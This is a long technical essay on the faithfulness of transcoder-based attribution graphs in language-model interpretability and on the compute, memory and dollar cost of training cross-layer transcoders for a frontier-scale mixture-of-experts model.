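Ameisen and colleagues tested whole replacement models by changing the residual stream at one token position and letting the change run through the later layers. They did this in the subject model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both. The changes followed random directions or the encoder directions of features, or reproduced the effect of altering an earlier feature. The two models match exactly before the change, so any difference afterwards comes from how they respond to it.

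One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of $2(1-0.8)=0.4$ times their squared length, so most of the discrepancy at this layer seems to be in direction rather than size.

As the discrepancies compound over more layers, the direction of the change gradually becomes less accurate, and its size can become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the error in size, since the subject model would rescale a growing residual stream and the local replacement model can't.

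The constant error vectors probably contribute too, because the part of the MLP output that they stand for would have changed with the input. CLTs with wider dictionaries didn't predict the effects of interventions any better, although their smaller error vectors should have helped. They predicted the direction of the effects about as accurately as smaller CLTs did, with signs that the largest were slightly worse, and their errors in magnitude were clearly worse.

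Attribution graphs still have some use despite these results. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is fairly good at showing which connections matter. Some of this agreement is nearly guaranteed, however. With attention frozen, direct effects run through fixed linear weights, so removing a feature has nearly the direct effect shown in the graph. The indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third, are the informative part of the test.

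### Feature splitting

As a dictionary gets wider, a general feature often breaks up into several specific ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature that promotes "during" fired on only some of the prompts, and these features were less general in larger CLTs.

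Splitting a feature into narrower ones can lower the reconstruction error because each narrower feature fits its own contexts more closely. The extra detail could be useful if the model distinguishes these contexts. But a researcher who wants to know why the model wrote "during" has to find all the narrower features and group them by hand. Different ones also appear on different prompts, which makes it harder to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

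A related problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for American cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features. A graph for a prompt about New York would then lack the general feature, even if the subject model uses the general concept on that prompt.

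Ameisen and colleagues note that a smaller CLT might reduce splitting but would also capture less of the model's computation. They suggest dictionaries that contain features at several levels of generality, such as the Matryoshka design that did best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests.

### Whether CLTs skip steps

CLTs may also leave out steps that the subject model takes, as the Copenhagen graph suggested. If the subject model computes B from A and then C from B, a CLT can learn a single feature that reads A and writes both B and C. The reconstruction is correct in both layers, but the graph shows C coming directly from A.

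In early 2026, researchers used a model with hand-set weights to show that a replacement can reconstruct MLP outputs perfectly without following the model's steps. The model takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the possible differences, and one neuron in the second layer combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every MLP output perfectly. The per-layer transcoders used a second-layer feature for the final step, as the model does, but the CLT never activated a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

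They argue that the training objective rewards this. Training discourages a CLT from activating more features, but once a feature is active, writing to another layer adds little or no penalty. TopK limits only the number of active features, so writing to more layers adds none. Anthropic's penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one. Concatenating four equally long vectors gives a vector only twice as long as each, whereas for four separate features the lengths would add up to four times that of one.

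The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, a JumpReLU CLT had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top output in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while with per-layer transcoders the contribution built up steadily with depth.

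The two designs can also lead to different conclusions about the same prompt. Gemma 2 2B has memorised a common software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With per-layer transcoders, the researchers found late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". This suggests that the model uses general grammar even for a memorised text. The CLT had no such features, and its graph made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

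One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, such as values other than +1 and −1, arguing that an incorrect circuit matters mainly if it leads to incorrect predictions. The lead researcher liked the test but replied that two different procedures can agree on every input, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The reply was that the objective encourages CLTs to miss this kind of feature.

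A third reader had trained CLTs on Qwen3 models with a separate penalty for each layer's decoder, which should stop the penalty from favoring features that write to many layers. The distribution of active features across layers hardly changed. This is informal evidence against the penalty's formula being the main cause.

Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests also give some reason to doubt that CLTs in the 18-layer model skipped many real steps. If they had, they should have responded less accurately than per-layer transcoders, but the direction of the response was about equally accurate for both. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error after one layer, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest ones.

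Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that, in two open CLTs, the less a feature resembled a neuron, the more of its output went to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer. Features unlike neurons contributed little to the Jacobian in their per-layer tests, so the cross-layer connections might not reflect the model's own computation. This remains a guess because they didn't measure the Jacobian of a CLT.

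Skipping may be more common in wider CLTs. A lookup table needs a feature for every case, which is easy with 16 inputs but impossible for most of what a language model does. A wider CLT has room for a longer table, so extra width could lower the reconstruction error while making the graph less faithful, although no one has shown this in a language model. One could test it by training CLTs of several widths and measuring how much of the influence on the output comes from the first few layers.

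### Design changes that compete with width

A skip transcoder includes a direct linear map from input to output, which lowered the error of McDougall and colleagues' Gemma 3 transcoders. Because the map is linear, researchers can trace attributions through it to earlier nodes, so it can move part of the MLP's output out of the error nodes without any extra features. But the map doesn't explain the computation in terms of new concepts. The tests with sparse neurons also give a reason for caution, because adding the same kind of map lowered the reconstruction error without improving predictions.

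Neuron initialisation starts training with the encoder directions set to those of neurons, plus a little noise. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron from 11 to 92 percent. Training also reached the same loss sooner, with fewer dead features. The increase in similarity does not show that the extra alignment is meaningful, because many encoder directions stay near where they start.

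Two stricter designs had higher reconstruction error. In the first, every feature belongs to one neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. Its error was 0.026 higher than that of a transcoder that was only initialized from neurons, but its KL divergence was slightly lower. The second adds a training term that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. Its error was 0.018 higher than a standard transcoder's and its KL divergence was also higher, but its Jacobian was closer to the MLP's. So reconstruction error, KL divergence and Jacobian similarity can rank the same dictionaries differently.

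These changes also add far fewer weights than widening the dictionary. Doubling the width of a 262,144-feature transcoder for Gemma 3 4B adds about 1.3 billion weights per layer, while the linear correction for sparse neurons has 6.6 million. If a similar correction improved a transcoder's predictions, it would make sense to add one before widening the dictionary.

### The case for wider dictionaries

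The case for wider dictionaries is stronger on coverage and readability than on faithfulness. As Ameisen and colleagues made their CLTs larger and trained them for longer, the features scored better on two automated interpretability tests, and the replacement model matched the subject model's top prediction more often. Given these results and the rise in graph scores, there is little reason to prefer graphs from a small dictionary on most prompts.

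Transcoders also have features for specific concepts that no single neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security". For each phrase, they picked the transcoder feature and the neuron in the first six layers that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that most strongly activated each one. With Gemma Scope 2 transcoders on Gemma 3 4B, the phrase appeared in 75.6 percent of cases for the features and in none for the neurons. In another example, where the model had to translate the Russian word for "red", the most relevant neuron responded to both "red" and "transparent", whereas a transcoder had features that responded only to "red".

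Neurons are also hard to interpret unless they are strongly active. A language model matching texts to units did about equally well for neurons and transcoder features when the examples included only each unit's strongest activations. When the examples covered the full range of activations, it did noticeably worse for neurons. Transcoder features are therefore safer for interpreting a graph in which many nodes are only moderately active.

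However, width alone isn't enough to get such features. On Qwen3-4B, a standard TopK transcoder with 262,144 features passed the phrase test for only 2.6 percent of phrases, while a Matryoshka version of the same width passed it for 21.7 percent.

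## The width and cost needed for a frontier-scale model

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the dimensions of their flagship models, so an estimate for a frontier-scale model has to start from an open one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. It has 61 layers and a hidden size (the number of dimensions in the residual stream) of 7,168. The 688-billion-parameter model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has the same number of layers and the same hidden size. A dictionary of a given width would take the same compute to train for either model, because the compute depends on the number of layers and the hidden size, not on the number of parameters.

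The other inputs vary in reliability:

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and hidden size | 61 and 7,168 | Published |
| Reconstruction error of a CLT with 30 million features | 21.7% | Measured on Claude 3.5 Haiku, assumed here |
| Fall in error per doubling of width | 11% | Measured on Qwen3-8B at smaller widths, assumed here |
| Error floor | 0, 9 or 18% | Assumed; 9 and 18% come from fits to GPT-4's residual stream |
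| Steps from the output back to a token | 2.3 or 4 | 2.3 measured on the 18-layer model, 4 assumed |
| Training tokens for 30 million features | 16 billion | Measured on Haiku, assumed here |
| Growth of training tokens with width $n$ | $n^{0.65}$ | Fitted to SAEs on GPT-4 |
| Computing speed | Half of an H100's peak | Assumed |

The error figure is probably optimistic for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, since larger models seem to need wider dictionaries and to gain less from each doubling.

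### From a target share to a reconstruction error

Suppose a researcher wants error nodes to account for at most 40, 20 or 10 percent of the influence on the output. Under the rough model of compounding used for the 18-layer model, a share $S$ over paths of $L$ steps allows an error per step of

$$e = 1-(1-S)^{1/L}.$$

One can convert this to a reconstruction error by again assuming that the input from error nodes grows in proportion to the length of the error vector. The starting point is the 18-layer model's CLT, which has an error per step of about 20 percent and a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent.

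| Target error-node share | Error per step over 2.3 steps | Reconstruction error needed | Error per step over 4 steps | Reconstruction error needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 11% | 12% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 9% | 1.9% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The 11 percent figure is the most reliable because it is close to what Anthropic measured on the 18-layer model. The others depend heavily on the assumed relation. If the input from error nodes grew with the squared length instead, a share of 20 percent over 2.3 steps would need a reconstruction error of 4.7 percent rather than 1.9 percent.

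Nobody has published a curve relating reconstruction error to graph scores. Ameisen and colleagues plotted both against width but didn't fit one to the other. Comparing figures from different groups doesn't establish the relationship either, since the cross-layer transcoders that Draye and colleagues trained had a higher reconstruction error than Anthropic's but a lower error-node share.

One could also skip the conversion and train the dictionary to raise the replacement score directly. Draye and colleagues tried this and got unstable, noisy results. They describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the replacement score, which is how most researchers use it.

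### Three widths

No curve gives the width needed for a target share, so it is more useful to ask what several widths would achieve. The widths considered here are 30 million features, as in Haiku's CLT; 100 million; and one billion, which would give each of the 61 layers about 16 million, as many as Gao and colleagues' widest SAE had for a single layer of GPT-4.

The next table starts from Haiku's error and reduces the part above the floor by 11 percent with each doubling. The floors come from SAEs on GPT-4's residual stream, so they show only what a floor might look like for a transcoder.

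| Features in total | Features per layer | Error with no floor | With a floor of 9% | With a floor of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 490,000 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 100 million | 1.6 million | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| 1 billion | 16 million | 12% | 16% | 20% |

Using the faster rate from the joint law, 14 percent per doubling, would lower these errors by at most two percentage points.

For paths of 2.3 steps, the error-node share would be about 49 percent with 30 million features. A billion features would lower it to 41 percent with no floor, 45 percent with a floor of 9 percent and 48 percent with a floor of 18 percent. For paths of four steps, the same increase in width would lower the share from 69 percent to between 60 and 68 percent, depending on the floor. In this estimate, going from 2.3 to four steps therefore changes the share more than a 33-fold increase in width.

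The one measurement to compare with these figures comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski's graphs for the 62-layer Gemma 3 27B. The error-node share was 51 percent, using per-layer transcoders with about 16 million features in total. This is near the bottom of the range for 30 million features, even though per-layer transcoders usually have longer paths than CLTs. Assuming four steps may therefore be too pessimistic, or those transcoders may reconstruct the MLPs better than Haiku's CLT did.

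#### The number of neurons as a minimum

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* recommends at least four features per MLP neuron, which gives a separate estimate of the width. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, with 3,072 neurons each. That makes 1.18 million neurons per layer and 72 million in the whole model, so a dictionary would need about 290 million features. With 100 million features, it would have only 1.4 per neuron, and with 30 million, it would have fewer features than the model has neurons.

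A.X K2 has fewer and smaller experts, with about 32 million neurons in total. Following the same advice would require 126 million features, less than half as many as for the other model, although a dictionary of any given width costs the same for both.

The advice comes from experiments with per-layer transcoders, and a CLT might need fewer features because one feature can serve several layers. The advice also concerns whether the features do more than copy neurons, not how large the error nodes are. Still, it is a reason to think 100 million features might be too few for a mixture-of-experts model of this size.

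### The training cost of a dictionary

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Let $F$ be the number of features over all layers, $d$ the hidden size, $L$ the number of layers and $T$ the number of training tokens.

Each feature has one encoder vector of length $d$. A CLT feature at layer $\ell$ also has a decoder vector for that layer and every later one, which makes $L-\ell+1$ in all. If features are spread evenly over the layers, the average is $(L+1)/2$ decoder vectors per feature. A CLT therefore has

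$$P = F\,d\left(1+\frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

weights, ignoring small terms such as biases and thresholds.

For each token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass and about twice as many operations on the backward pass. This gives six floating-point operations (FLOPs) per weight and token:

$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{CLT}} \approx 6\,F\,d\left(1+\frac{L+1}{2}\right)T.$$

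A per-layer transcoder has one encoder vector and one decoder vector per feature, so its cost is

$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{per-layer}} \approx 12\,F\,d\,T.$$

Ameisen and colleagues published two cost estimates for CLTs on Google's Gemma 2 models, and they can be used to check the formula. The 2B model has 26 layers and a hidden size of 2,304, and the 9B model has 42 layers and a hidden size of 3,584.

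| Subject model | Features | Tokens | Formula | Anthropic's estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $4.0\times10^{20}$ | $3.8\times10^{20}$ | 5.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $7.3\times10^{21}$ | $6.9\times10^{21}$ | 5.2% |

The agreement shows that the formula counts operations in much the same way as Anthropic does. Anthropic's figures are also calculations, so matching them doesn't show that a real run would use this much compute.

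Anthropic converts these two FLOP counts to about 210 and 3,844 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, assuming that training uses half of the chip's peak speed. That is $1.8\times10^{18}$ FLOPs per hour.

### Applying the formula to DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, so the average feature in a CLT for it would have 31 decoder vectors and one encoder vector, each of length 7,168. A CLT with 100 million features would have $10^8 \times 7{,}168 \times 32$ weights, or about 23 trillion. This is 14 times as many as the model itself has.

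Wider dictionaries need more training tokens. Haiku's CLT was trained on 16 billion tokens. If the rule for GPT-4 also applies to CLTs, one with 100 million features would need 35 billion tokens and one with a billion features would need 156 billion.

| | 30 million features | 100 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 16 billion | 35 billion | 156 billion |
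| CLT weights | 6.9 trillion | 23 trillion | 230 trillion |
| CLT training FLOPs | $6.6\times10^{23}$ | $4.8\times10^{24}$ | $2.1\times10^{26}$ |
| H100-hours for a CLT | 370,000 | 2.7 million | 120 million |
| H100-hours for per-layer transcoders | 23,000 | 170,000 | 7.5 million |

It is uncertain how the number of training tokens should grow with the number of features. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps only slightly more slowly than the number of features. If tokens grew in proportion to features, the CLT with 100 million features would take 1.5 times as much compute to train, and the one with a billion would take 3.4 times as much.

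Training per-layer transcoders takes one sixteenth as much compute as training a CLT of the same width on the same number of tokens. The compute needed to train a CLT with 100 million features could instead train per-layer transcoders with about 540 million, enough to meet the rule of four features per neuron. The longer paths in per-layer graphs would offset at least some of that advantage.

#### Compared with training a frontier model

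Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs. Training a CLT with 100 million features would take about 1 percent of that, and one with a billion features would take 43 percent. The institute's speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is $1.5\times10^{26}$ FLOPs, less than the billion-feature CLT would need.

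These totals are for older models, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020. OpenAI hasn't published a FLOP figure for its more recent GPT-6 Astra. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) estimates that training took 90 to 120 days at a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour, for a total of $500 million to $1 billion.

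At the same hourly price, a CLT with 100 million features would cost 7 to 9 million dollars, or about 1 percent of Infobae's estimate for Astra. A CLT with a billion features would cost 300 to 420 million dollars, or roughly half of that estimate. H100s are older and should be cheaper to rent than Blackwell chips, so the true price per hour might be lower.

The large developers have enough chips for either run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of Anthropic's computing capacity in December 2025 equivalent to 1.19 million H100s, for everything the company does, including serving its products to customers. Using all of that capacity, Anthropic could train the CLT with 100 million features in a little over two hours and the one with a billion in about four days. A university group with eight H100s would need 38 years for the smaller run.

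#### Compared with training the subject model

The comparison is much worse for DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, a mixture-of-experts model that takes little compute to train for its size because each token uses only a fraction of the weights. At the usual six FLOPs per active parameter, training it takes about $2.9\times10^{11}$ FLOPs per token. Training the CLT with 100 million features would take $1.4\times10^{14}$ FLOPs per token, nearly 500 times as many.

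The CLT needs only 35 billion training tokens, but training it on them would take as much compute as training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 16 trillion tokens, which is comparable to the entire pretraining of a large open model. A CLT with a billion features would take about 45 times as much compute.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues described their features for Claude 3 Sonnet as incomplete and thought the full set was quite likely orders of magnitude larger. They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had taken. They didn't give a calculation, but the one above supports their prediction for a CLT trained without any shortcuts, although a billion features might still be far from the full set.

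### Real training runs

Half of a chip's peak speed is an ambitious target for this kind of training. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features in each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, or about 1 million features, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. The formula gives $3.7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs, which would take about 20 H100-hours at half of peak speed. The actual run took nearly seven times as long.

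If a frontier-scale run were equally inefficient, the CLT with 100 million features would take 18 million H100-hours and cost $45 million to $63 million. A company with specialised engineers would probably be more efficient.

#### Memory

Training a dictionary with 23 trillion weights would take about 370 terabytes of memory, since common setups use about 16 bytes per weight for the weight itself, its gradient and the optimiser's running averages. That would fill 4,600 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The chips also need room for intermediate results, so about 9,000 would be more realistic. With that many chips, the ideal run would take 12 days. The billion-feature CLT would need around 90,000 chips for nearly two months.

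Anthropic, Google, and Draye et al. deal with this by dividing the dictionary among the chips. In Anthropic's setup, each chip stores some of the features and computes their contribution to the reconstruction. The chips then sum these contributions, and each updates its own features.

#### Network traffic

Adding up these contributions is harder for a CLT than for per-layer transcoders. The features on one chip can write to many layers, so the chips have to exchange reconstructions for all of those layers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is 437,000 numbers per token, or 0.87 megabytes at 16 bits each. Over 35 billion tokens, each chip would contribute about 31 petabytes.

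A per-layer transcoder writes to a single layer, so its chips only have to exchange 7,168 numbers per token. Ameisen and colleagues say that each chip does the same number of FLOPs for both designs, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs more network bandwidth, by a factor equal to the number of layers in the model. They advise anyone training a CLT to spend more time optimising network operations.

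They also suggest a remedy they hadn't tried, in which each chip would store the decoder weights for a slice of the output dimensions instead of for a subset of the features. The chips would then only need to exchange the index and strength of each active feature, which is a few hundred pairs of numbers per token instead of hundreds of thousands of values.

#### Stored activations

Anthropic saves the subject model's activations to disk before training the CLT. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, saving the input and output of every MLP at 16 bits per number would take 1.75 megabytes per token. Training 100 million features on 35 billion tokens would therefore require about 60 petabytes of storage.

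According to the announcement by McDougall's team, Google stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than 1 trillion weights for all the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover five models. A single CLT for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need more than half as much storage and over 20 times as many weights.

The 60 petabytes could be an overestimate. The same calculation gives 39 terabytes for the CLT on Llama 3.2 1B, but Draye and colleagues report about 20 terabytes before compression, which is what storing one vector per layer instead of two would take. They also compressed the activations by a factor of up to 3.6 by storing each number in 8 bits, which would reduce 60 petabytes to 17. However, they report that this introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent, about as large as that of Anthropic's CLT for the 18-layer model. Some of this rounding error should average out during training,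 but it would still matter if the target reconstruction error is a few percent.

Another option is to recompute activations during training instead of storing them. A forward pass of DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes less than a thousandth of the FLOPs needed to train the CLT on the same token. But shuffling would still require a large buffer of activations, and Ameisen and colleagues got much worse results when they didn't mix tokens from different texts.

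### Ways to lower the cost

The formula assumes that every weight is used for every token. But only a few hundred features are active on any one token, and the decoder multiplies the weights of all the others by zero. A sparse kernel is code that skips these multiplications.

Skipping them greatly reduces the compute needed to train a CLT, because nearly all of a CLT's weights are in the decoder. In the CLT for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 31 of every 32 weights are decoder weights. If those weights took almost no compute, training would take 1/32 of the FLOPs, and the run with 100 million features would need 84,000 H100-hours, or $210,000 to $290,000.

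Ameisen and colleagues estimated similar savings from sparse kernels but hadn't implemented them. McDougall and colleagues used them for Gemma Scope 2, and the FLOPs for a CLT grew about linearly with the number of layers, rather than with its square as they do with ordinary code. Google nevertheless trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of weights, which still grows with the square of the number of layers.

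The savings in time are also smaller than the savings in FLOPs, because looking up scattered weights in memory is slow compared with multiplying large matrices. In tests by Draye and colleagues, sparse decoding was faster only below about 20 active features when the dictionary was 8 times as wide as the hidden size, and below about 100 when it was 32 times as wide. The dictionary with 100 million features would be about 230 times as wide as the hidden size at each layer, so sparse decoding should easily be faster. But their run on Llama 3.2 1B already switched to sparse decoding partway through and still took nearly seven times as long as the ideal run without sparse decoding. As the FLOPs fall, network traffic is also more likely to limit speed.

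Making the encoder sparse on the backward pass as well would cut the FLOPs by another factor of three. However, JumpReLU training also sends a gradient to some inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues think it plausible that this doesn't matter, but they hadn't tested it.

#### Fewer weights

Ameisen and colleagues also suggest sharing decoders. Each feature would have a single decoder vector, and one linear map for each pair of layers, shared by all features, would convert it for use in later layers. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 1,830 maps would have 94 billion weights, and the whole CLT would have 1.5 trillion instead of 23 trillion. This would reduce memory and FLOPs by a factor of 15. However, features could no longer have unrelated effects in different layers, and nobody knows how much reconstruction error this would add.

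A mixture-of-experts dictionary divides the features into groups and uses a small router to choose which groups to evaluate for each token. This would reduce the encoder's compute, which is most of the compute that remains once the decoder is sparse. If the router chose the wrong groups, it would leave out features that should be active, and the higher reconstruction error might offset some of the savings.

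McDougall and colleagues save training time by initializing a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones. They go through the layers in order, copying features from each single-layer dictionary and skipping any that closely match one already copied from an earlier layer. The target L0 starts high and falls over the first 50,000 steps. In their example, a crosscoder (a related multi-layer dictionary), the decoder vectors ended training fairly similar to their initial values. This suggests the single-layer features were a useful starting point, although a short training run can also leave weights near their initial values.

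#### Using the model's own neurons

The alternative that takes the least compute is to skip the dictionary and train the linear corrections for sparse neurons described in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. These would have about 3 billion weights for all 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Training them on 160 million tokens, the number Shabalin and Piotrowski used, would take a few dozen H100-hours at half of peak speed.

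Neurons may also be more useful in mixture-of-experts models. In the test with two-word phrases, neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, responded to the right phrase in 20.1 percent of cases, while neurons in Gemma 3 4B almost never did. This is still far below the rate for Gemma Scope 2 transcoders.

### Costs outside the formula

A developer may have to pay for several training runs to find a good sparsity penalty, since its strength affects both L0 and the error. A test run with a dictionary one tenth as wide costs about 2 percent as much. But the right penalty can change with width, as it did for Haiku, so settings from a narrow run may not work for a wide one.

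Every new subject model also needs a new dictionary, unless it is a finetuned version of a model that already has one. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues finetuned the pretrained models' dictionaries on conversations, which was faster than training new ones. It is less clear whether this would work after the long reinforcement learning runs that developers now use, because these may change a model much more.

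A person or, more likely, another language model also has to interpret the features. Draye and colleagues' software runs a CLT over about 10 million tokens, saves the texts that activate each feature most strongly and passes them to a language model, which describes the feature. They don't report what this costs. GPT-6 Astra costs 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens, according to the Tribune. If each description takes 2,000 input and 100 output tokens, labelling with this model would cost 2.5 cents per feature, or 2.5 million dollars for 100 million features and 25 million dollars for a billion.

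A cheaper model could write most of the descriptions. One could also describe features only when they appear in a graph, to avoid paying to describe features nobody looks at. Collecting examples could be harder, because a sample of 10 million tokens would miss the rarest features.

Computing an individual graph takes little compute compared with training the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues say that the compute is proportional to the number of active features on the prompt and is mostly spent on backward passes through the subject model. A 100-token prompt with 235 active features per token would need about 23,500 backward passes, or roughly eight minutes on the equivalent of one H100 running at half of peak speed. A developer can spread the training compute over many prompts.

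### The range of estimates

At 3 dollars per H100-hour, the training cost of a CLT for DeepSeek-V4-Pro varies as follows:

| | 30 million features | 100 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decoder with the full theoretical savings | 34,000 dollars | 250,000 dollars | 11 million dollars |
| Dense decoder at half of peak speed | 1.1 million | 8 million | 360 million |
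| Dense decoder with the inefficiency of the Llama 3.2 1B run | 7 million | 54 million | 2.4 billion |

At a given width, the cost varies by a factor of more than 200, mainly depending on how efficient the sparse kernels are. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model could afford a CLT with 100 million features even in the worst case, and one with a billion features if the kernels are efficient.

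Whether these widths would be enough depends mostly on the floor. With no floor and paths of 2.3 steps, reaching an error-node share of 40 percent would take about 1.4 billion features. Training them would take about three quarters as much compute as training Grok 4 did with dense decoding, but only 2 or 3 percent as much with perfect sparse decoding. A floor of 9 percent would raise the requirement to around half a trillion features, which would take hundreds of times as much compute as Grok 4 even with perfect sparse decoding. With a floor of 18 percent, no width would reach 40 percent.

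Reaching a share of 20 percent would be impractical even without a floor. It would take about 60 trillion features if the input from error nodes grows with the length of the error vector, or 270 billion if it grows with the squared length. With either floor, no width would be enough unless the developer also allowed more active features, shortened the paths or changed the design of the dictionary.
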